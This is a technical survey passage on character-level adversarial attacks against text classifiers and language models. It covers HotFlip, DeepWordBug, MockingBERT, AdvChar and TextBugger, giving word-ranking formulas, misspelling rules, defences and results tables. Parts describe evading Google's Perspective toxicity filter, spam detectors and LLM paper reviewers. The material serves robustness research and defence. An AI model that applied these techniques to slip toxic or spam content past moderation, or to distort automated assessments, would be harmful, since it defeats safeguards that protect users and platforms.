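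In the best-known example, changing *mood* to *mooP* in a sentence about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the classifier's prediction from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). The classifier's initial confidence was low, and most texts needed more than one edit. At a confidence threshold of 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about one in 24. If those edits fall in different words, roughly one word in four is misspelt, several times the rate in hurried typed conversation. About 80% of the edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

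These edits do damage partly because a character-level model computes a representation for any string of letters, and one wrong letter can move that representation close to an unrelated word. The classifier's nearest words to *loral* (altered from *local*) were *moral* and *coral*, and those to *pas!t* (altered from *past*) included *pasture* and *pastor*.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered texts by having at least three crowd workers label the topic of each of 600 news items. Half of the items were adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the topic survives the changes, but weaker evidence that the full meaning does. The workers didn't judge whether the errors looked natural.

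### How good the estimate is

A derivative describes how the loss changes when the input changes very slightly, as if 1% of an *a* became an *o*. A real flip replaces the whole letter, and the loss may curve between the two. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* compared the estimates with the true increases in loss on German sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order, and the estimates varied less than the true values. So the estimates are useful for ranking edits but poor at predicting the size of the effect. The paper's translation attack therefore sorted its beam by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit.

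How much gradients help also depends on the attacker's goal. When the goal was to spoil a translation in any way, random edits to every word did nearly as well as gradient-based ones. With one deletion per word, the German BLEU score was 5.7 for random edits and 5.6 for gradient-based ones. When the goal was to remove a particular word from the translation, the gradient attack needed to change 1.9 characters on average and the random attack 6.5.

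*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) used the gradient only to shortlist flips, then ran the model on them. Against a classifier of toxic comments, this took an average of 3.2 flips, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10, 13.8 for greedy HotFlip and 56 for random flips. Greedy HotFlip's higher average came almost entirely from the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeated swear words. On the rest, it needed 2.24 flips, compared with 2.16 for the beam of 10.

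### Training against the attack

HotFlip is fast enough to use for adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the flips from a single gradient calculation to save time. They then attacked the trained classifier with the full beam search.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
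| With random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the letters' embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples gave the most protection and slightly improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still worked on 69% of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues say the main reason is that the test used a stronger attack than the training did.

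Training on gradient-chosen edits also gives a model some protection against errors that people really make. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* reports that this training raised the German BLEU score on real misspellings from 17.2 to 21.7, while training on random edits of the same kinds raised it to 20.2. Training on the random edits also lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points, which training on the gradient-chosen edits did not do.

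A model that withstands HotFlip may still fail on edits that HotFlip overlooks. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues measured this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) by trying every allowed combination of typos. They used small networks and only replaced characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, up to three in a film review and two in a news text.

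| Texts and training | Accuracy on clean text | Under HotFlip | Under the worst typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Reviews, HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Reviews, verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| News, ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| News, HotFlip examples | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| News, verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On film reviews, some combination of typos still produced a wrong answer for most reviews after adversarial training, even though the training had appeared to solve the problem. The gap between apparent and worst-case robustness was much smaller on news. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) also found that adversarial training worked well on news when few edits were possible. With up to two swaps and two neighbouring-key errors, all within the first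 35 characters, the training raised worst-case accuracy from 60.1% to 84.9%.

The "verifiable" rows show a different defence, in which Huang and colleagues calculated limits on the network's output that cover all the allowed typos at once, and trained the network to give the right answer within those limits. Guarantees are much weaker when the attacker can use any letter and can also insert and delete letters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) used a classifier that was right on 74.8% of clean news texts, and could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8% of texts at edit distance 1 and 13.9% at distance 2.

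### Harmful letters and likely typos

The gradient contains no information about keyboards or spelling habits. It led HotFlip to put a capital *P* at the end of *mood* and an exclamation mark inside *past*, which few readers would take for typos. More ambitious attacks produce stranger words. To change "therapist" to "psychopath" in an English translation, the attack in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* turned the German *Psychotherapeut* into *Psy6hothearpeiut*.

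*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that people are likely to notice such edits and that a simple spelling checker can counter them. HotFlip's vocabulary rule makes the edits easier to detect with a spelling checker, because it ensures that nearly every altered word is missing from the dictionary. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, agree that readers can notice the changes but point out that the content and people's judgement of it stay the same, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't need to hide the tampering.

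An attacker who does need to hide the edits can restrict the choice of letters, for example to neighbouring keys. On film reviews, three such errors, chosen by gradient, still cut accuracy from 79.8% to 36.5%. The exhaustive search also found ordinary-looking typos that HotFlip had missed, such as *sern* for *seen* and *tour* for *your*.

### Models that hide their gradients

HotFlip can't attack a commercial service directly. Gil and colleagues instead trained their own toxicity classifier, attacked it with HotFlip, and then trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices. Given a text, the second network outputs a position and a new letter without calculating gradients. They used it to alter 136 toxic comments and sent the results to Google's Perspective service. Its label changed from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic for 42% of them, after an average of five flips. In a separate check,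 annotators rated 87.6% of altered toxic comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

Even an attacker with full access to a subword model can't compute gradients for individual letters, because no derivative passes back through the tokenizer. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes HotFlip's way of ranking characters as valid only for character-level models.

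The estimate does work for replacing whole tokens. If the current token has embedding e(r) and its replacement has embedding e(w), the estimated change is (e(w) − e(r)) · ∇J, with the gradient taken at e(r). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this formula to find the replacements in a model's reasoning that would most harm another model trained on that reasoning.

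Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested token replacement on six small language models, and gradient-guided choices did more harm than random ones on all of them. On GPT-2, however, the token ranked highest by the gradient did only slightly more harm than a random one. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, the loss was about 8.5 for random tokens and 8.9 for the top-ranked ones. It reached 11.65 when the attacker ran the model on the 100 highest-ranked candidates and kept the one that gave the highest loss.

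### Why whole words need extra rules

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words, using a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The mathematics is the same, with one entry in the vector for each word. But a misspelt word usually remains recognisable, while replacing a word can change what the sentence means. Changing *good* to *bad* in "this was a good movie" would raise the loss, but the classifier would be right to change its answer.

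They therefore allowed a replacement only if the embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and both words were the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing common grammatical words or using another form of the same word. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. Even these replacements did not always preserve the meaning. For example, one changed *exudes* to *infuses* in a remark about an actor's lack of charm.

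## Ranking words by querying the classifier (DeepWordBug, 2018)

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still find out which words matter by changing the text and watching the output. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that Gao and colleagues published in 2018, tests every word this way and then misspells the most important ones. It mainly targets word-level classifiers. Almost any misspelling makes such a model treat the word as unknown and replace it with a placeholder, so it hardly matters which letter changes, and the attack depends mostly on which words it chooses.

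### Score, sort, misspell

The attacker sets a limit ε on the edit distance between the original and the altered text. DeepWordBug first queries the model to score every word and sorts the words from highest to lowest score. It then misspells them one at a time, in that order, until the total edit distance reaches ε.

The published algorithm has no step that checks whether the label has changed. If the second misspelling fools the classifier and ε is 30, the attack still keeps making edits until it reaches that limit. It also doesn't update the scores after an edit, whereas HotFlip recalculates its gradients each time. This keeps the number of queries low, because it grows only in proportion to the length of the text and the misspelling step needs no queries. However, the text may end up with far more errors than the attacker needs.

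DeepWordBug misspells a word by swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter, deleting one or inserting one. Gao and colleagues' examples for *Team* are *Taem*, *Texm*, *Tem* and *Tezam*, respectively. Any new letter is chosen at random and need not come from a neighbouring key, and the edits are not limited to the inner letters of a word.

### Four scoring functions

Write F(text) for the probability that the classifier gives to the class it chose for the original text. With gradients, an attacker could estimate how much a change to word xᵢ would lower F. Gao and colleagues replace the estimate with a measurement. The Replace-1 score is the drop in F when the placeholder for unknown words, written here as u, takes the place of one word:

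Replace-1(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … u … xₙ).

For a word-level model, this is exactly the effect of misspelling that word and no other.

The next two scores come from the way recurrent networks work. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a running memory at each word, so it can produce a prediction after any number of words. The Temporal Head score is the change in F when the network reads one more word:

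Head(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

This ignores everything that comes after the word. The Temporal Tail score works from the other end and measures what the word adds to the text that follows it:

Tail(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).

The Combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses:

Combined(xᵢ) = Head(xᵢ) + λ · Tail(xᵢ).

Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the Head scores in a single pass, but this only helps an attacker who can read its intermediate predictions. A black-box attacker sees one answer per submitted text and has to submit each opening separately. For a text of n words, Replace-1, Head and Tail each take about n queries, and Combined takes about 2n.

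### One sentence, four rankings

Gao and colleagues illustrate the scores with the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Suppose a review classifier gives this sentence a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word | F with this word unknown | F for the text up to this word | F for the text from this word on |
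|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| is | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| definitely | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| my | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| favorite | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| restaurant | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For *favorite*, the Replace-1 score is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The Head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", which gives 0.94 − 0.83 = 0.11. The Tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant", which gives 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. With λ = 1, the Combined score is 0.46. The same subtractions for the other words give:

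| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| definitely | 0.04 | **0.27** | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| my | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| favorite | **0.15** | 0.11 | **0.35** | **0.46** |
| restaurant | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An attacker limited to one edit would misspell *definitely* under the Head score and *favorite* under the other three. Head undervalues *favorite* because *definitely* has already raised the classifier's confidence to 0.80. Tail undervalues *definitely*, scoring it near zero, because "my favorite restaurant" is clearly positive without it. An attacker using Tail with two edits would therefore misspell *favorite* and *restaurant*.

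Replace-1 and Combined both select *favorite* and *definitely*, but Replace-1 scores *definitely* only 0.01 higher than *restaurant*. When two words convey the same thing, removing either one changes the classifier's output little, so both can get low Replace-1 scores even though removing them together would change it a lot. Testing words one at a time therefore gives an exact score for a single misspelling but an unreliable one for an attacker who intends to misspell many words.

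### Eight datasets and two classifiers

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets covering news topics (AG News), Amazon and Yelp reviews (each in a two-rating and a five-rating version), encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), questions sorted by subject (Yahoo! Answers) and spam (Enron). They attacked a word-level LSTM, a recurrent network that read each text forwards and backwards, and a character-level CNN, a nine-layer network that applies filters to short runs of letters. Against the CNN, the attack replaced single characters, usually with a space, as in *co_ld* for *could*.

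The attacker could make up to 30 edits. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy over the eight collections, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as a loss of 50%.

| How the attacker chose | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By gradient (as printed) | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
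| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

One of the printed gradient results for the LSTM is wrong. On AG News, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but the paper prints 10.13%. The next row, for five-rating Amazon reviews, also has 10.13%, which is correct there to within rounding, so the AG News figure may be a copying error. If the accuracies are right, the gradient average should be about 21.0% instead of 16.5%, which is still far below any of the four scores.

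Gao and colleagues' gradient baseline ranks words by the size of the gradient alone, which is cruder than HotFlip's method. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that gradients are a poor guide, although they suggest it does. Ebrahimi and colleagues had compared HotFlip with a weak black-box attack, so neither experiment shows which approach is better when both are at their strongest.

The random baseline may also be weaker than it looks. AG News texts average 40.6 words, so 30 random misspellings should turn about three-quarters of a text into placeholders, yet the LSTM's accuracy only fell from 90.5% to 89.3%. One possible explanation is that many of the random choices fell on the padding that fills up short texts. Longer texts give better evidence that ranking helps. Reviews in the two-class Yelp dataset have about 130 words, so 30 edits alter less than a quarter of the words. Random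 edits left accuracy at 95.4%, while edits chosen by Tail score reduced it to 34.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why the best score depends on the model

Tail and Combined each did best on four of the eight datasets against the LSTM, and Replace-1 was never the best. Against the CNN, however, Replace-1 beat the other three scores on seven of the eight.

The design of the two networks probably explains most of this. An LSTM reads text word by word, so half a sentence is a fairly normal input for it, and its prediction at that point reflects the words it has read. The CNN reads letters and looks for patterns that span several of them. When the attacker cuts the text off at each letter, most of the cuts fall in the middle of a word. The difference between the CNN's predictions for "my fa" and "my fav" is a poor guide to how much damage replacing the *v* would do in a complete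 sentence. Replace-1 keeps the rest of the text and tests almost the same change that the attack will make.

The reason Tail did so much better than Head against a bidirectional LSTM is less clear. Gao and colleagues object that Head ignores later words, but Tail has a similar limitation because it ignores earlier ones. Part of the answer may be where the decisive words usually appear in a review or news item.

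### Which word, not which letter

The kind of misspelling made little difference to the LSTM. When Gao and colleagues attacked it on AG News with each of the four edits, three worked about equally well because they all produce the same placeholder. Swaps did worse because each one counts as two edits, so a budget of 30 allows only 15 misspelt words. Varying the vocabulary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words also had little effect.

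The same mechanism helps explain why the altered texts also fooled models that the attacker had not queried. Gao and colleagues generated misspelt texts using one LSTM and tested them on others that differed in reading direction and in whether they used pretrained word embeddings. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All of these models replaced unknown words with a placeholder, so a misspelling that removed an important word from one model's input generally removed it from the others'. These results are weaker evidence about models that process subwords or letters.

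The choice of misspelling matters if a spelling corrector cleans the text before it is classified. Gao and colleagues tested this with a small Python corrector and an LSTM that correctly classified 88.45% of the unaltered news texts.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| One swap | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| One replacement | 12.3% | 74.9% |
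| One deletion | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Two replacements | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Two deletions | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Without a corrector, a second edit to the same word doesn't help the attacker, because the first has already made the word unknown to the classifier. With a corrector, deleting two letters per word lowers accuracy to nearly 25%, the level of random guessing among four classes. A corrector can easily remove an inserted letter, but a word missing two letters could often be any of several words. An attacker who expects a corrector therefore has a reason to edit each word more heavily, which also makes the words harder for people to read.

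Adversarial training also helped. After Gao and colleagues trained a classifier further on 20,000 altered texts and their originals, its accuracy on DeepWordBug's texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on clean texts fell slightly. They also considered rejecting the classifier's low-confidence answers. This would not have worked on the Enron mail, where 90% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.9. This may be partly because the attack makes every edit it is allowed, so it continues to misspell the most important words after the label has changed.

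### An unknown word is a clue in itself

The method assumes that the placeholder is neutral, so that replacing a word with it only removes information. This is not true in the Enron collection, where about 70% of the unknown words occur in spam, probably in part because spammers were already disguising their words. One of Gao and colleagues' example spam messages offers to "ref inance" a loan before the attack changes it.

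Every misspelling therefore counts as evidence of spam. Gao and colleagues found that the attack was better at making ordinary mail look like spam than at getting spam through. Still, changing *news* to *nwes* and *thousands* to *thuosands* in the loan offer lowered the estimated probability of spam from 0.9995 to 0.1356. The attack raised that probability from 0.002 to 1 for a message about gas pipelines by misspelling nearly every word, with results such as *woulg*, *hvae*, *ststem* and *caethage*.

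### Readability without readers

Gao and colleagues did not test whether people could still read the altered texts. They argue that capping the edit distance keeps a text close to the original. They also say psychologists have shown that people can read sentences with a few typing errors, citing the 11% loss of reading speed that Rayner and colleagues measured. They add that readability is subjective and that they believe most readers would understand their examples.

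That evidence fits the attack poorly. The 11% comes only from swaps of inner letters. DeepWordBug also changes first and last letters and inserts random ones, and both slow readers down much more. The experiment altered about 40% of the words, while 30 replacements affect about 74% of the words in an average AG News text and 55% in DBPedia. The argument is stronger for the Enron mail, where the attack alters 16% of the words in an average 190-word message. Even that is about three times the error rate of hurried typed conversation, so few readers would mistake the result for careless typing.

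A fixed budget of 30 edits can therefore scatter a few errors through a long text but damage a short one almost completely. The accuracy figures for the shorter texts show how easily misspellings can keep a word-level model from recognizing its input. They are weak evidence about adversarial examples as strictly defined, because a person must still be able to read those correctly.

### Ranking words with fewer queries

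DeepWordBug uses most of its queries for the ranking, which could be a problem when a service limits or charges for requests. TextBugger, covered below, first finds the important sentences and then scores only the words in them. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) replaces whole words and scores the importance of every word in one pass through a separate model, which is trained to attend to the words that matter for classification. A second score reflects how much replacing the word changes the target's prediction, so the ranking still requires queries to the target, but far fewer.

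Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, do without a second network. Their WordScoreAttack counts how often each word appears in a collection of labelled texts similar to those the target classifies. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, the score is

score(w) = log( P(w, positive) / P(w, negative) ), with P(w, positive) = (f + 1) / (N + V).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in positive reviews, N is the total number of words in those reviews and V is the size of the vocabulary. The formula for negative reviews is the same. Adding 1 prevents a division by zero when a word never occurs in one of the classes. Suppose *superb* occurs 499 times in positive reviews and 99 times in an equally large set of negative ones. Its score is log(500/100), or about 1.6. If there are more than two classes, the attacker compares each class with all the others combined. The attack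 leaves out rare words and very common grammatical words.

The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words for the predicted class, one at a time, and stops as soon as the label changes. Each word gets up to four random attempts. If none succeeds, the attack keeps the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word. It makes only one edit per word and leaves the first and last letters unchanged, but it may split a word or join two. Typical results are *mastreful*, *supreb* and *defini tely*.

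Jezabek and Singh tested the attack on 500 film reviews and a BERT classifier, which takes subwords as input. Altering up to 40 words per review lowered accuracy from 88% to 26.6%. The attack succeeded 70% of the time and took 83 queries on average. An exhaustive search for a single damaging edit, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, took 1,574 queries on average and lowered accuracy only to 66.8%. The two attacks follow different rules, so the gap doesn't come from the ranking alone. When Jezabek and Singh limited their own attack to one edit per review, accuracy stayed at about 73%, and they report its success rate as 15% in one place and 18% in another. That version took 133 queries, so using word counts requires far fewer queries than a full search but misses some edits that a full search finds.

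The altered reviews again contain many errors. At four attempts per word, 83 queries correspond to about 20 altered words in an average review, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each review. Jezabek and Singh checked by hand that people would probably still classify the altered reviews correctly. With a much tighter limit of 20 words and one attempt each, accuracy still fell to about 60%.

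Unlike DeepWordBug, a method based on word counts gives a word the same score in every text, so *favorite* counts as strongly positive even in "not my favorite restaurant". The method also requires labelled texts of the right kind, which are easy to find for film reviews but much harder for a company's private moderation rules.

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that review scientific papers, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A paper has far too many words to score one by one, so they first asked the model to review the unaltered paper and looked for passages in it that overlapped with the review. They then used DeepWordBug and four other attacks to alter only those passages, looking for changes that raised the paper's scores. They found that simple changes to the text could easily distort the models' assessments.

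### Leaving the explanation unchanged

Some services explain a classifier's answer to users by highlighting the words that contributed most to it. A person who checks the highlights might notice an attack if the classifier seems to rely on odd words. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvChar, an attack designed to change the label while leaving these highlights mostly unchanged.

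The attack takes its ranking from the explanation, which already assigns an importance to every word. It replaces one character in the most important word and requests a new explanation. It then compares the order of the words in the two explanations:

S = ‖ order before the edit − order after the edit ‖.

If S is above a set limit, the attack fails and stops. If the label has changed, the attack succeeds and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the edit and moves on to the next word. In the restaurant example, the altered form of *favorite* would have to stay near the top of the list even as the classifier's label changed to negative.

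Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested AdvChar on seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, with three explanation tools. It did best overall with LIME, which explains a single answer by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar texts. These are the averages over the seven models, with TextBugger for comparison. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews.

| Texts | Success, AdvChar | Success, TextBugger | Characters changed, AdvChar | Characters changed, TextBugger |
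|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.6% | 68.9% | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| AG News | 74.6% | 58.3% | 1.8 | 56.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 78.3% | 47.0% | 2.1 | 91.9 |

AdvChar's main advantage is that it needs few changes, but its success rate is not always higher. Against BERT on SST-2, AdvChar with LIME succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 79% for TextBugger. With SHAP, another explanation tool, AdvChar's average success rate on AG News was only 53%.

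AdvChar also appears to need few queries, about 18 per text on SST-2 with LIME and 34 on AG News. However, LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text to produce each explanation, and these figures presumably exclude those runs. The attack needs few queries only if the service supplies the explanations.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured how much the explanations' highlights overlapped before and after the attack, where 1 means that they are identical. On SST-2, they reported overlaps of 0.57 to 0.77 for AdvChar and 0.28 to 0.36 for TextBugger. AdvChar preserves the highlights mainly in the explanation tool that the attacker used. When SHAP explained texts that AdvChar had prepared against LIME, the overlap on SST-2 was only 0.11 to 0.14. A service could therefore make such attacks easier to notice by checking suspicious texts with a second tool. Brief adversarial training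 also reduced the attack's success rate on SST-2 to about 25% for the three retrained models.

AdvChar's edits are less like ordinary misspellings than DeepWordBug's. AdvChar is designed to use characters that look like the originals but are unfamiliar to the model, which a typist would rarely produce by accident. Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared the highlights by eye but did not ask readers whether the altered words looked natural.

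### DeepWordBug on newer models

Researchers still use DeepWordBug as a standard test, though often in a modified form. The version in TextAttack, a software library of attacks on language models, tries all four edits on each word and uses the most damaging one. It skips common grammatical words, never alters the same word twice, and keeps the original limit of 30 on edit distance. Trying several edits makes sense for current models because a subword model reacts differently to each misspelling.

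*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used the library to attack ModernBERT, a recent and faster successor to BERT. The task was to predict which of two long answers to a question people would prefer. DeepWordBug changed the model's prediction on 25% of the test items, compared with 15.6% for TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The model was right only about 65% of the time on clean text, so many of its predictions were probably close calls that a small change to the text could reverse.

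The same altered texts also affected GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its accuracy fell by a relative 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%, while TextFooler's synonyms lowered it by only 2.6%. The attack had ranked the words using ModernBERT, so querying GPT-4o directly might have lowered its accuracy further with the same number of edits.

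## Misspellings against commercial text services (TextBugger, 2019)

*TextBugger*, which Li, Ji and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2019, concentrates on the sentences that matter, compares several misspellings of each word and stops as soon as the label changes. DeepWordBug instead scores every word in a text and keeps making random misspellings until it reaches its limit on edits. TextBugger's method is better for an attacker who pays for each query or wants to alter as little as possible. The team tested it on text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller companies. These services return a confidence score with each label.

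### From the sentence to the word

The black-box attack splits the text into sentences and submits each one separately. It discards any sentence that gets a different label from the whole text and sorts the rest by the service's confidence. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts, and only a few express the opinion that determines the label.

Within a sentence, the attack scores each word by deleting it. If F is the confidence in the original class, the score of word j is

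C(wⱼ) = F(w₁ … wₘ) − F(w₁ … wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁ … wₘ).

This is close to DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score, but TextBugger removes the word instead of substituting a placeholder, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the service handles unknown words. The score is only a rough guide, because the attack misspells words rather than deleting them. TextBugger therefore generates five altered versions of the highest-scoring word, submits the text with each of them, and keeps the version that lowers the confidence most. If the label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the altered text becomes too different from the original.

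In an example with invented confidences, a service labels the review "We arrived at eight. The soup was awful. Our waiter was kind." negative with a confidence of 0.80. On their own, the three sentences get 0.60, 0.96 and 0.08 for negative. The attack drops the third sentence because it counts as positive, and starts with the second because it has the highest confidence. Deleting *awful* from that sentence lowers its confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, so the word scores 0.41. The other three words score 0.03 or less. The attack then tries its five changes on *awful*.

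| Change | Rule | *awful* becomes | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | only in words of fewer than six letters | aw ful | 0.42 |
| Delete a letter | never the first or last | awul | 0.57 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | never the first or last; only in words of more than four letters | afwul | 0.55 |
| Replace a character | with a lookalike or a neighbouring key | awfu1 | 0.46 |
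| Replace the word | with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings | terrible | 0.82 |

It keeps *aw ful*, and the review now counts as positive.

The attack saves queries on longer texts. Suppose a review of 216 words has twelve sentences of 18 words each, and the attack alters ten words across two of them. It needs 98 queries: 12 for the sentences, 36 for the words in the two sentences and 50 for the candidates. Scoring every word would take 216 queries before the first edit. A text twice as long has about twice as many sentences to submit, so Li and colleagues are too generous when they say that the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the text. Still, one query per sentence is far fewer than one per word.

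The published algorithm goes through every word of the top sentence, including *the* and *was*, before it moves on to the next one. The paper's examples don't match this procedure. In one, three changes in two sentences (*Unf0rtunately*, *terrib1e* and *wea k*) shifted the rating Amazon's service gave a film review from 100% negative to 89% positive. The program that produced this example presumably skipped words with low scores.

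### How the rules limit the damage

The rules for swaps and deletions, at least, follow from the research on reading, since they leave the first and last letters in place. Spaces go only into short words because a long word might split into two real ones, although the table of examples in *TextBugger* breaks this rule with spaces in *foolish* and *cliches*, which have seven letters. The replacement rule covers both common typing slips, such as *n* for *m*, and deliberate disguises, such as *terrib1e*. Spammers used this kind of disguise, which works only if the reader doesn't look closely.

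The fifth change replaces whole words rather than editing characters. It swaps *foolish* for *silly*, or *awfully* for *terribly*, and sometimes only capitalizes a word, as in *No* for *no*. Li and colleagues noticed that word2vec, a common set of embeddings, places *better* close to *worst*, so they used GloVe instead and said that its neighbours are guaranteed to have similar meanings. But GloVe also learns from the words that occur near each other, so it can place opposites close together too. Because TextBugger's success rates include these word replacements, they don't measure the effect of misspelling alone. The distortion is probably small, since word replacement was among the least used of the five changes, but the paper gives no success rates without it.

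The most effective change depended on the service. Inserted spaces were the most common choice against Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services, while character replacements dominated against IBM's and all the toxicity detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training text already contained ordinary slips such as swaps and deletions, whereas a word containing a digit is more likely to be unknown. If so, an attack that picks the most harmful candidate will tend to select less natural errors.

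### The similarity threshold

To keep the meaning intact, TextBugger compares the altered text with the original. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network trained to represent the meaning of sentences, turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity of the two lists p and q is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).

If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24/25 = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (5, 0) would give 15/25 = 0.60. The attack requires at least 0.8, so it would accept the first pair and reject the second.

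The 0.8 similarity threshold seldom seems to have mattered much. In the white-box tests on long film reviews, almost 90% of the altered texts had a similarity of 0.9 or more. A few wrong letters among two hundred words hardly change the encoder's output, however much they affect the sentence that contains them. The encoder may also respond to misspelt words differently from a human reader. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether two sentences mean the same, even though attacks count as successful when they pass a similarity threshold. A minimum score of 0.8 is easy to apply as a filter, but passing it is weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning.

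### When the attacker has the model

With access to the model, the attack skips the sentence step and ranks the words by derivatives. The Jacobian is a table with a row for each word and a column for each class. Its entries are the derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ,

which give the change in the confidence for class j when word i changes slightly. The attack reads off the column for the correct class, sorts the words by that number, and then tries the same five changes on each word in turn.

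HotFlip uses derivatives to choose both the position and the new letter, while TextBugger uses them only to choose the word and then measures the effect of each candidate replacement. Each word enters these models as 300 numbers, so its derivative also has 300 numbers, and the TextBugger paper doesn't say how its formula combines them into one score.

Li and colleagues trained and attacked three kinds of classifier: a CNN, an LSTM and logistic regression (LR), which adds up weighted evidence from the input. The texts were film reviews from IMDB (216 words on average) and Rotten Tomatoes (32 words), and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not (55 words). For comparison, they altered 10% of the words at random.

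| Texts | Model | Success, random words | Success, TextBugger | Words TextBugger altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LR | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| IMDB | CNN | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LR | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | CNN | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Comments | LR | 1.4% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
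| Comments | CNN | 0.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| Comments | LSTM | 0.9% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

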